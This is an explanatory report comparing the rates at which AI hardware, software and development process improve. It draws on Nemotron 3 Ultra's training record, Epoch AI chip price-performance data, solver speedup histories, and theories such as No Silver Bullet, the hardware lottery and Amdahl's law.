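# How fast hardware, software and development process change in AI engineering

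## Hardware, software and process, and how their rates of change are measured

AI engineering is building, running and maintaining systems that depend on trained models. It has three parts. *Hardware* means the chips, memory, networks and data centers that developers use to train and run the models. *Software* covers the training algorithms, the training data, the models, and the code that trains the models and serves them (runs them to answer users' requests). The *development process* is the way people and AI tools specify, build, test, review, release and maintain these systems.

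Whether these parts change at different rates matters to at least two groups. Reliability engineers predict a system's failures partly from its past record, which becomes less useful when someone replaces a part. Forecasters extend trends in chips and algorithms to estimate what later models will be able to do, so an error about either trend, or about how one affects the other, carries into the forecast. Any ranking of the parts by speed depends on what "faster" means and the unit used to measure it.

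### One model from chip to user

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how a large language model was made in enough detail to show the hardware, software and process involved. The hardware included NVIDIA's GB200 chip, which its engineers used for a late stage of training and to measure how fast the finished model answers. They spread the work over many chips, so the network between them is also part of the hardware.

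The software starts with the design of the model, which has 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), of which 55 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens of text, choosing the first 15 trillion mainly for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality. It then trained the model further on worked examples, automatically scored tasks, and guidance from more than ten specialist "teacher" models. The company then published the weights, including a compressed version, along with data and training recipes. Another layer of software, the serving program, schedules users' requests and runs the model on the chips.

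The process is easiest to see where things went wrong. Training diverged twice, meaning that the model's prediction error began to rise when it should have kept falling. Engineers traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a shortcut they had taken to reduce traffic between chips. They had lowered the numerical precision used to add up one layer's corrections. They went back to an earlier saved copy and restored the old precision, and training recovered. They never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens, but they kept the error under control by going back to the 15-trillion mark and shrinking the training steps early. The team settled for a run of 20 trillion tokens. In the first case, engineers changed the code because of a limit in the network, and they could undo the change because their process included monitoring and saved copies.

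Some components fall into more than one category, and low-precision number formats are the clearest case. NVIDIA trained most of Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, which stores each number in four bits instead of the older sixteen or eight. Using fewer bits saves memory and can save time, but the full benefit requires chips with circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and code that keeps training stable despite the rounding. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) presented a method for keeping training stable and tested it on a 12-billion-parameter model, whose error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version through 10 trillion tokens.

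*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek stored a large share of the model's weights in four bits, even though existing chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit by 8-bit numbers. Future chips could in theory do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently. If they do, the same model will run faster on them, and that gain, too, could be counted equally well as hardware or software progress.

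On older chips, programmers have to handle the format in software. Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, ran the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model on AMD's MI250, which has no 4-bit matrix circuits, so the code must unpack every number first. An early version produced about 60 tokens per second, but its output was wrong because one step of the calculation returned zeros and the next used weights in a scrambled order. The first corrected version ran at about 15 tokens per second. Months of rewriting, which do not appear on a chip's data sheet, raised that to about 74 on the same number of processors.

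AI models also belong to both software and process. To prepare training material for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had a DeepSeek model write solutions to mathematics and science problems and an OpenAI model grade them. Both models are software by the definition above, but NVIDIA also used them as tools in the process of building Nemotron.

### Three senses of rate

The *improvement rate* is the factor by which some measure of performance or cost gets better in a year. The *replacement rate* is how often a new version of a part replaces the old one, whether or not it is better. The *adoption rate* is how fast a new practice or tool spreads among those who could use it.

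Replacement rate and improvement rate can rank the same parts in opposite orders. According to *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), new chips bring a jump in serving performance about once a year, while the serving code changes every day, with releases sometimes only days apart, so the benchmark reruns its tests nightly. The code is replaced far more often, but whether it also improves faster depends on the size of each step. In an invented example, a new chip gives 1.5 times the performance of last year's. If daily code updates each add 0.05 percent, they compound to a factor of about 1.2 over the year, which is less than the gain from the chip. If they each add 0.2 percent, the factor is about 2.1, and the code improves faster.

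A new version can also be worse. Huang tested a copy of the serving code that developers had moved onto a newer base. It ran at about 53 tokens per second, compared with 74 for the earlier copy, because a setting specific to that chip was lost in the move.

Replacement can be measured by when developers release a successor or by when people stop using the older version. DeepSeek's report on V4 dates from June 2026 and the one on its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September. NVIDIA followed Nemotron 3 Ultra with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) four months later. These intervals between releases don't show when users switched, and the later models are not always the same size as the earlier ones. The gap between release and replacement in use can be wide for chips, and Huang's MI250s stayed in service despite yearly launches.

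Adoption is harder to observe. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least in public, and 8-bit training as promising. Within about a year, NVIDIA had used its 4-bit method on a 550-billion-parameter model. That is quick for a first user, but an adoption rate is the share of all possible users who have adopted a method, and a few reports from leading companies aren't enough to calculate it.

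Figures that appear to measure improvement can also reflect adoption. *Price-performance* is computing performance per dollar spent on hardware. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates it for AI chips from each quarter's purchases. The figure therefore rises when buyers move to a newer generation of chips, which may be well after that generation came out.

### Annual factors and doubling times

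Some sources state improvement as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it has doubled after T years when g to the power T equals 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / ln g.

Epoch AI's figure for growth in chip price-performance is 1.49× per year, which means a doubling about every 1.7 years. Something that grows 3× per year doubles about every 7.6 months. When a source gives only the total change over several years, the average yearly factor is that total raised to the power of one over the number of years. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That averages about 2.5× per year, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

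Converting between growth factors and doubling times assumes steady exponential growth, but actual progress may be uneven, as it is for chips, which arrive in generations. The conversion also works only for quantities with a true zero. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities doesn't have one, and its progress is reported in points per year. A gain of 14 points therefore has no doubling time and can't go in the same column as a 1.49-fold gain in price-performance.

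### Units for hardware and software

The basic unit of computation in AI is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which computers usually use to approximate real numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

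Erben and colleagues set out two ways to estimate it. The first starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, by the duration of training and by the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved, typically 20 to 60 percent for language models. The second starts from the model:

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, plus about four to work out how each parameter should change. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two thousand NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, would need roughly 95 days for that at 40 percent of peak. The shortcut is fairly accurate: for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed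 count came out only about 6 percent higher.

A four-bit FLOP counts the same as a sixteen-bit FLOP, although suitable chips perform low-precision operations faster. A team can therefore get more FLOP per dollar from chips it already owns by switching to a lower-precision number format, and anyone who compares the figures carelessly will attribute the gain to hardware.

Software improvement is usually measured as *algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI, in its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, prefers the term "software progress", because better training data may account for much of the fall. Both terms use a unit from hardware, the FLOP, so software has improved by a factor of two when the same result takes half as many FLOP.

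To put a single technique on that scale, researchers use the *compute-equivalent gain*. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
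3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the plain model would need five times the compute to match the improved one, the gain is 5. This figure applies only to the benchmark and model family on which it was measured. Teaching a model to use a calculator might improve its arithmetic as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, but not improve its translation.

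The gain may also change with the amount of compute, in which case the technique is a *scale-dependent improvement*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, accordingly write the gain as a function f(C): the new method matches the old method's result at compute C while using only C/f(C). A little algebra shows when f stays constant. Suppose the old method's avoidable error falls with compute as a·C^(−α) and the new method's as b·C^(−β). Setting the two results equal gives

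f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's error falls more steeply, the gain grows with compute, even without any new inventions. With α/β at 0.8, for instance, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.5.

Hardware and software progress are hard to compare because part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from larger training runs, which cheaper and more plentiful chips make possible. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress across a series of models can look exponential against one reference algorithm and zero against another.

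*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If training compute grew fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold and double about every three months. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adopts the measure as a useful simplification and acknowledges its limits. The measure doesn't capture how software gains differ with scale. It also doesn't distinguish between achieving an existing capability with less compute and reaching a new one, and the first may well progress faster than the second.

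### Why process has no agreed unit

No comparable measure exists for the development process. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, treated human effort as a separate factor from hardware and algorithms, and suggested measuring it by funding or quality-adjusted years of research. Both measure inputs, so neither would change if a team improved its process and got twice as much from the same hours.

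Measures of output have the opposite problem, since they can change when nothing has improved. Examples include code changes per engineer, time from idea to release, and the share of defects that reach users. A team that skips its tests will release sooner, but a larger share of defects will probably reach users. Cunningham and colleagues list among the largest unknowns how AI companies divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and how much the models themselves contribute to research. Without such figures, outsiders can hardly tell how productive the process is, let alone how fast it is improving.

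Software figures also include some process gains. When better experiments lead to a better training recipe, the result is counted as algorithmic progress. Other process gains are not counted at all. NVIDIA's second rollback discarded about a trillion tokens' worth of training, equal to about 5 percent of the 20 trillion tokens the finished model was trained on, and the 6 × N × D estimate of that model's training compute omits this loss. A team that spots such a problem sooner saves money and time, but the estimate stays the same.

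Ranking hardware, software and process by rate of change therefore requires choosing a measure before gathering data. Replacement and adoption rates can be used for all three, by counting how often a team changes its chips, models or review rules and how many teams have adopted each change. But these rates don't measure benefit well. A common outcome, such as the cost of a correct answer, does measure benefit, but the credit for it must then be divided among three parts that help one another. Brundage noted that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner, while better software lets a single model use more hardware.

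### Reliability and predictability

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of tasks. This definition follows the international standard quoted in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST. The standard distinguishes reliability from accuracy, the closeness of results to the true values, and from robustness, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. The number of tasks greatly affects the probability. If failures are independent, a system that succeeds on 99 percent of tasks has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 in a row, while one that succeeds on 99.9 percent has about a 90 percent chance.

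*Reliability engineering* is the discipline of estimating such probabilities, finding out why systems fail, and designing and maintaining them to fail less. Each estimate applies to a particular system under particular conditions, and changing one component can shift it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares one model in 16-bit and 4-bit form. Both forms had a success rate of 52.2 percent on a set of programming problems, but on a test of command-line work the rate fell from 24.4 percent in 16-bit form to 22.1 percent in 4-bit form. Some of that drop may be chance, since the score on another test rose by nearly two points, but an engineer who needed the model for command-line work would want to measure again.

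The *predictability of capabilities* is how well someone can say in advance what a model will be able to do. Training compute is the usual guide, because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Erben and colleagues consider it the best proxy available before release, but one that is weakening because developers now get more of their gains from letting models compute longer before they answer and from training data that other models generate. A model's capabilities can be predictable even if the model is unreliable. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict that next year's model will solve half of a set of programming problems, but a company that needed those problems solved would still have a system that fails on half of them.

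## Theoretical reasons for expecting different rates

People have argued since at least the 1980s about which part of computing advances fastest and have reached opposite rankings. Much of the disagreement arises because some writers use "software" progress to mean how fast programs run, while others mean how quickly people can build them.

### Hardware as the fast part

The best-known argument that hardware outpaces software comes from *No Silver Bullet* (1986), by the computer scientist Frederick Brooks. Brooks pointed out that the price-performance of computers had grown a millionfold in 30 years, or about 1.6× per year. No other technology had come close, so he concluded that hardware was improving unusually fast while software was improving at a normal rate. He attributed the difference to computer makers' shift from assembling parts to running an industrial manufacturing process.

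Software had no equivalent, he argued, because most of its difficulty is *essential*, meaning that it comes from specifying, designing and testing a large set of interlocking concepts. The *accidental* difficulty comes from expressing those concepts in a programming language and working within the limits of the machine. Better tools remove accidental work, but essential work stays hard because the parts of a program are nearly all different, so making a program larger means designing new parts rather than repeating existing ones. Programs must also fit rules and interfaces that other people chose arbitrarily, users keep asking for changes, and no drawing captures the whole structure.

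Brooks concluded from this that no single technology or management method would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Eliminating all accidental work would make a project ten times faster only if that work had taken up nine-tenths of the time, and he doubted that it did. High-level programming languages had already brought at least a fivefold gain by removing accidental work, which left less for later tools to remove. He did expect many smaller advances to add up to a tenfold gain. Spread over a decade, that would be about 1.26× per year.

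All three of his measures concern how people build programs and how well the programs work, so the slow part in his account is mainly the development process. He did not estimate how fast algorithms improve.

*The Specification Paradox* (2026) and *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) apply the distinction to generative AI. Both argue that AI makes code and documentation easy to produce but leaves the essential work, such as understanding what users need and weighing design choices. This describes how teams use the tools now, and it could change. A system that drafts specifications or picks the next experiment would reduce the essential work too, which the definitions allow.

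Making code easier to write may also help indirectly with essential work. Brooks thought that clients cannot state their requirements fully until they have tried a working version, so he recommended rapid prototyping. If AI makes prototypes easier to build, a team can try more of them and may settle on a specification sooner.

The chip industry's trade press carried a stronger claim in 1998, that nothing in software improves at a geometric rate, meaning by a steady factor each year. The reasoning was that a chip can run any program, while a good application depends on someone understanding the task. For example, personal computers probably had enough power for a truly useful grammar checker, but programmers did not know enough about meaning in language to write one. Language models now correct grammar well. Their developers did not have to write down the rules, but trained the models on text,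 using far more computation than a 1998 computer could supply. Training thus lets software benefit from faster hardware in a way that the 1998 argument left out. The claim was also wrong about how fast programs run, at least for one important kind of program.

### A thousandfold from machines and a thousandfold from algorithms

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to assign aircraft to routes. Software progress is easy to measure in the programs that do this, called solvers, because researchers can run old and new versions on the same computer. In *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002), Robert Bixby, who co-founded the solver company CPLEX, credited machines and algorithms with about a thousandfold speedup each between 1987 and 2001. Together they cut a year of computing to about 30 seconds. A thousandfold gain in 14 years averages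 1.6× per year, the same rate that had made hardware progress seem anomalous in 1986.

In later slides, *Linear Programming* (2022), Bixby put the gains from 1988 to 2004 at 3,300-fold for algorithms and 1,600-fold for machines. One production-planning problem took 29.8 days with the 1988 version of CPLEX and 59 seconds with the 2003 version on the same computer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar pattern for mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Their solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, or about 1.9× per year. This contradicts the claim that nothing in software improves geometrically.

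The solver record is less steady than these figures suggest. Bixby found no significant algorithmic gain in linear programming from 2004 to about 2015, followed by roughly a threefold gain on large problems over seven years. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best solvers from the two ends of that period:

| Source of speedup, 2001–2020 | Total gain | Average per year |
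|---|---|---|
| Hardware | about 20× | 1.16× |
| Algorithms for linear problems | about 9× | 1.12× |
| Algorithms for mixed-integer problems | about 50× | 1.22× |

Hardware therefore improved more than one kind of algorithm and less than the other. The 50-fold figure is also far below the nearly 700,000-fold speedup that doubling every 13 months would give over 21 years. The choice of problems probably explains part of the gap. Koch and colleagues counted only problems that both old and new solvers could finish within a day. On one benchmark, the old solvers could not finish 149 of 240 problems in that time even on a modern computer. If those failures counted as 24-hour runs, the speedup on that benchmark would be 335-fold.

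Solvers may not be typical, either. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examined 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem exactly. About half had barely improved, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent per year. The share of families that improved faster than hardware rose with problem size, from 18 percent at a thousand data points to 43 percent at a billion. Hardware improved smoothly, but algorithms went long periods without improving and then improved suddenly. The study doesn't cover neural network training because it produces approximate answers, though scale-dependent improvements in AI also bring larger gains on larger training runs.

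*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates because faster hardware drives algorithmic progress, even though large companies make chips and scattered researchers invent algorithms. Researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but be unable to explore most of them until computers become fast enough. If so, algorithmic progress should slow down when hardware progress does. The stall in linear programming fits this prediction, since it began at about the time that single processors stopped getting much faster, but the continued improvement of mixed-integer solvers fits it less well.

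None of these figures include the time people spend writing the program. Software Carpentry, a group that teaches programming to scientists, published *The Missing Side of the Triangle* in reply to Bixby's thousandfold claim. The post calls development time the neglected third side, after hardware and algorithms. It divides the total time into D, which people spend writing and fixing the program, and R, which the computer spends running it. If each takes 30 days, a millionfold faster solver cuts R to about 3 seconds but only halves the total. The post estimates that D has improved by a single-digit multiple since 1987. This estimate is the author's impression and has no data behind it, but it is consistent with the 1986 essay's view that development improves slowly.

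### Hardware as the slow part

Algorithms and chips can also develop in directions that do not suit each other. Koch and colleagues noticed that newer mixed-integer solvers are designed to search fewer possibilities, while newer processors add cores, which mainly help by searching more possibilities at once. As of 2020, no leading solver used graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that dominate AI training, because GPUs work best on dense tables of numbers and the tables in these problems are mostly zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports increasingly effective use of GPUs on linear programs, so algorithms adapt, but it takes years.

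Chips adapt slowly because they take a long time to design and make. A next-generation chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard textbook, cites a much higher industry estimate for a leading design, more than $540 million in 2020, up from about $30 million in 2006. It also cites a survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version. Because mistakes are so expensive, engineers check a design for a long time before they commit to it. Manufacturing then adds a delay that no design tool can remove.

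Meanwhile, the programs the chip will run keep changing. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) states that AI evolves over months and hardware over years, so chip designers must plan for workloads that do not exist yet. For example, they have to choose years ahead which number formats the circuits will support.

In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (2026), Shibo Chen, an architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, predicts that chip development cycles could fall to a third of their present length, with many projects taking six to nine months, because engineers can now test and fix designs much faster. This is an insider's forecast, without figures from finished projects. Chen also expects limits on manufacturing capacity to show up sooner as design speeds up.

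Hardware can improve quickly even if each chip takes three years to develop. A company with three design teams that start a year apart can launch a new chip every year. A chip line with a new version every two years improves by an average of 1.5× per year if each version is 2.25 times better than the last. The long development time mainly affects how well a chip suits the software in use when it launches, because its designers have to guess in advance what that software will be.

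Chips also influence which software researchers develop. Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. By 1989, researchers had the basic training method, backpropagation, and had used it to train a deep network to recognize images. But processors of the time handled the matrix multiplications these networks need badly, because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Neural networks became widely accepted only after researchers in the 2000s began using GPUs, graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognize cats, and a year later another team did it with two processor cores and four GPUs.

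Chips built for today's AI could now hold back other ideas in the same way. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the transformer, the design behind most language models. Because chipmakers optimize for it, models that generate text by diffusion (gradually refining a noisy draft) may lose out, even if they would be better in the long run.

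Hooker concedes that the hardware lottery theory is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks might have failed on other chips too. Researchers can also influence which chips manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. DeepSeek did something similar when it stored weights in four bits before chips could take full advantage of them. But if the hardware lottery is real, past rates of algorithmic progress apply to methods that suited the chips of their time, and other chips might have produced a different rate.

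### Pace layers

Another approach ranks the parts of a system by how quickly they change. The writer Stewart Brand introduced *pace layers* in a 1999 book about civilization, borrowing from an architect's account of the layers of a building. *Pace Layers Thinking* (Brand and Saffo, 2015) lists his six layers from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. In a healthy society, innovation happens in the fast layers, while the slow layers provide stability and constrain the fast ones.

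Drew Breunig applied the idea to AI in July 2026, in *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support*. Breunig's diagram has 14 layers, from prompts at the top, which change within days, to energy production and human-made data at the bottom, which change over decades. Models change faster than training methods, training methods faster than chip design, and chip design faster than data centers. Training data appears at three levels, with synthetic data near the top, data from hired experts in the middle, and ordinary human writing and other work at the bottom. A single rank for "software" would hide most of that variation. The development process is just as spread out, with the tools that run AI agents near the top and the organizations adopting AI below chip design.

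Breunig's description is not evidence. He drew it up from notes taken during ten days of conferences and gives no measurements. Brand called his own diagram "a data free document". In *Pace Layers*, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling recommends the method as useful but admits that nobody can quantify or falsify it.

Release dates would partly test Breunig's version by showing whether developers replace models more often than training methods, and training methods more often than chips. But they would show only how often each layer is replaced, not how fast it improves. A layer's place in this order may also change. Breunig argues that heavy investment has already cut the time needed to build data centers from decades to years.

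### The bottleneck argument

The nine-tenths rule in *No Silver Bullet* is a case of *Amdahl's law*, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out for computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, coding accounts for 30 of them, and an AI tool makes coding five times faster. Coding now takes 6 days and everything else still takes 70, so the cycle takes 76 days, which is 1.32 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the cycle would still take 70 days, so the overall speedup can't exceed 1.43 times. These numbers are illustrative, and real values for coding's share of the cycle and the coding speedup have to come from workplace data.

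After that first gain, coding takes up only 6 days of the 76-day cycle, or 8 percent, so a better coding tool could save at most 6 days. Faster hardware could save more. If 40 of the other 70 days are spent waiting for training runs, chips that are twice as fast would save 20 days and shorten the cycle to 56.

Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. *The Specification Paradox* notes that people have to understand, check and maintain the code that AI produces. Ten extra days of review would lengthen the 76-day cycle to 86 days and reduce the speedup to a factor of 1.16, and 24 extra days would wipe it out. *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* likewise explains that AI can propose chip designs faster than engineers can reliably reject the bad ones, so progress depends on how quickly they can reject them.

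Amdahl's law assumes the amount of work stays fixed. Software Carpentry observes that scientists usually take on larger problems when computers get faster, so their programs run for about as long as before. A development team could likewise keep coding for 30 days and write five times as much. It would do in 100 days what used to take 220, a 2.2-fold speedup. That holds only if the extra code needs no extra design or review, but the argument about essential difficulty implies it would need a good deal of both.

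### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories could be true at once because they concern different parts of the system or different senses of "rate". Each theory makes at least one prediction that data could contradict.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential difficulty | No single tool makes whole projects ten times more productive within a decade | A tenfold gain in finished work of equal quality after teams adopt one tool |
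| No geometric gains in software | On fixed hardware, software does not improve by a steady factor each year | Long runs of compounding gains, which solvers have already shown for running speed |
| Hardware drives algorithms | Algorithmic progress slows when researchers' computing power stops growing | Algorithms that keep improving at the old rate through a long hardware slowdown |
| Hardware lottery | Methods that suit current chips spread, even when a rival needs fewer FLOP for the same result | Rapid adoption of methods that run poorly on current chips |
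| Long chip cycles | New chips support the number formats and model designs of two or three years earlier | New formats that reach chips within months of their invention |
| Pace layers applied to AI | Developers replace models more often than training methods, and training methods more often than chips | Release and retirement dates in a different order |
| Amdahl's law | Faster coding shortens the whole cycle by much less, and other steps take up a growing share of it | A gain for the whole cycle above 1/(1 − p), with the same work and no other step faster |

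The theories differ most clearly on what happens when hardware progress slows. If researchers need ever faster computers to discover better algorithms, software progress should slow too. Hooker gives a reason to expect the opposite. Programmers neglected efficiency while chips were improving quickly, so many easy improvements remain, and a slowdown would give programmers a reason to look for them. Testing this in AI requires figures for the total computing power available to researchers, because a company can make up for slower progress in chips by buying more of them.

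## Records of chips, models and prices

According to Epoch AI, AI chips hardly improved in performance per dollar in 2023, yet the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Buyers were spending more, so AI researchers as a group did not run short of computing power while chip progress stalled. There has therefore not yet been a slowdown in the growth of computing power that would test whether software progress depends on hardware.

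These estimates are observational. Researchers fit trends to sales figures, prices, model sizes and test scores that companies produced for other reasons. Chips have data sheets and prices, so the hardware trend needs little more than arithmetic. Training algorithms have neither, so researchers have to infer their rate of improvement from a statistical model of how performance depends on compute, and the choice of statistical model can change the estimate a great deal.

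### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch's analysts divided the total performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. They measured performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic gets the same score either way, so the move to low-precision formats does not inflate the trend.

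Performance per dollar grew by 1.49× per year on this measure, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

The performance per dollar of individual chips changed little. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023, gave about a quarter more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, because of price cuts and inflation. The Blackwell chips GB200 and GB300 gave about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much as the H100. Their share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 percent in the fourth, 47 percent in early 2025 and 79 percent by the end of that year. Over the same period, the share of the H100 and the similar H200 fell from 71 percent to 1 percent. The unusually fast adoption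 of Blackwell therefore explains much of the jump in overall performance per dollar after mid-2024.

A longer comparison gives almost the same rate. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. That is 1.5× per year over nine years. This comparison uses only two chips, but the match suggests that the flat period and the jump after it roughly cancel out.

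The measure's main weakness is that it uses peak speeds from data sheets, but real workloads also depend on memory, networks and serving code. Prices are also uncertain. Epoch AI uses a single representative price for most chips, and it counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. The figures count chips sold, including some that were not yet running.

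Electricity is another cost, and the energy efficiency of hardware has grown at a similar pace. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimated that it has historically doubled every two years. That estimate predates Blackwell chips.

### Memory and the links between chips

Besides arithmetic, serving a large model takes memory capacity to hold the weights, memory bandwidth to move them to the processor, and interconnect to carry data between chips. Epoch AI's dashboard has no separate annual rate for any of these three. The closest measure is an index the institute introduced in November 2026, which rates chips for serving models by their arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year by this index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×.

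Both figures include the effect of buying more chips, so dividing one by the other removes that effect and leaves a gain of about 1.8× in serving capacity per unit of arithmetic. Memory, interconnect or both must have improved faster than arithmetic did that year, although a combined index cannot show which. The 1.49× figure may therefore understate how fast hardware is improving for a company that mainly serves users.

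Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, as bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The supply of processors themselves did not limit production.

### How much of the growth in compute is spending

Training compute for the leading language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. On a fixed budget, chips improving at 1.49× per year would take 23 years to provide the same increase. According to Epoch AI, the growth came from using more chips at once, training for longer, and using better chips. Using more chips and training for longer cost money, and the cost of training has risen 3.5× per year.

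Training compute grew 5× per year and spending on training grew 3.5×, so compute per dollar grew about 1.4× per year from all causes combined. That is close to the trend in chip price-performance, although the two trends cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply together, spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in training compute.

The market as a whole shows a milder version of the same pattern. The computing power of chips sold per quarter has grown 2.5× per year since 2024. Price-performance grew 1.49× per year, so spending must have grown about 1.7×. The sales records behind the price-performance figure show a similar increase, from about $22 billion per quarter in early 2024 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, or 1.8× per year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports faster growth in compute spending at individual companies, 4× per year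 at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, counting compute for both research and serving users.

The largest training runs have thus grown about twice as fast each year as chip sales. That can't go on indefinitely, because a single run would eventually need all the chips there are. A forecaster who extends the 5× trend is mostly predicting how much companies will be willing and able to spend on training, and only to a small extent how much chip engineering will improve.

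Construction time limits how fast that money can turn into compute. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. If training compute kept growing 5× per year, it would grow about 25-fold in that time, while performance per dollar would slightly more than double. The owner has to settle the site and power supply long before knowing which models will be trained there.

### Estimating software progress from old test scores

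Most later work on software progress starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They wanted to know how much less compute a newer model needs to predict text as well as an older one. They considered only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Their method has five steps:

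1. Gather records. For about 231 models published from 2012 to 2023, they noted the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss L, a measure of prediction error. The loss came from tests on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.
2. Choose a formula that links loss to size. They used L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is error that no model can avoid, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.
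3. Add the date. They assumed that better methods make D tokens in year Y work like D × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) tokens in a base year Y₀, and likewise for parameters. The rate g is the software progress they wanted to measure.
4. Fit the formula to the records. The regression produces β, which describes how much extra data helps, and a date coefficient equal to β × g. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss.
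5. Divide the date coefficient by β to get g. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the rates for parameters and data add up to a rate for compute, and the halving time is ln 2 divided by that total.

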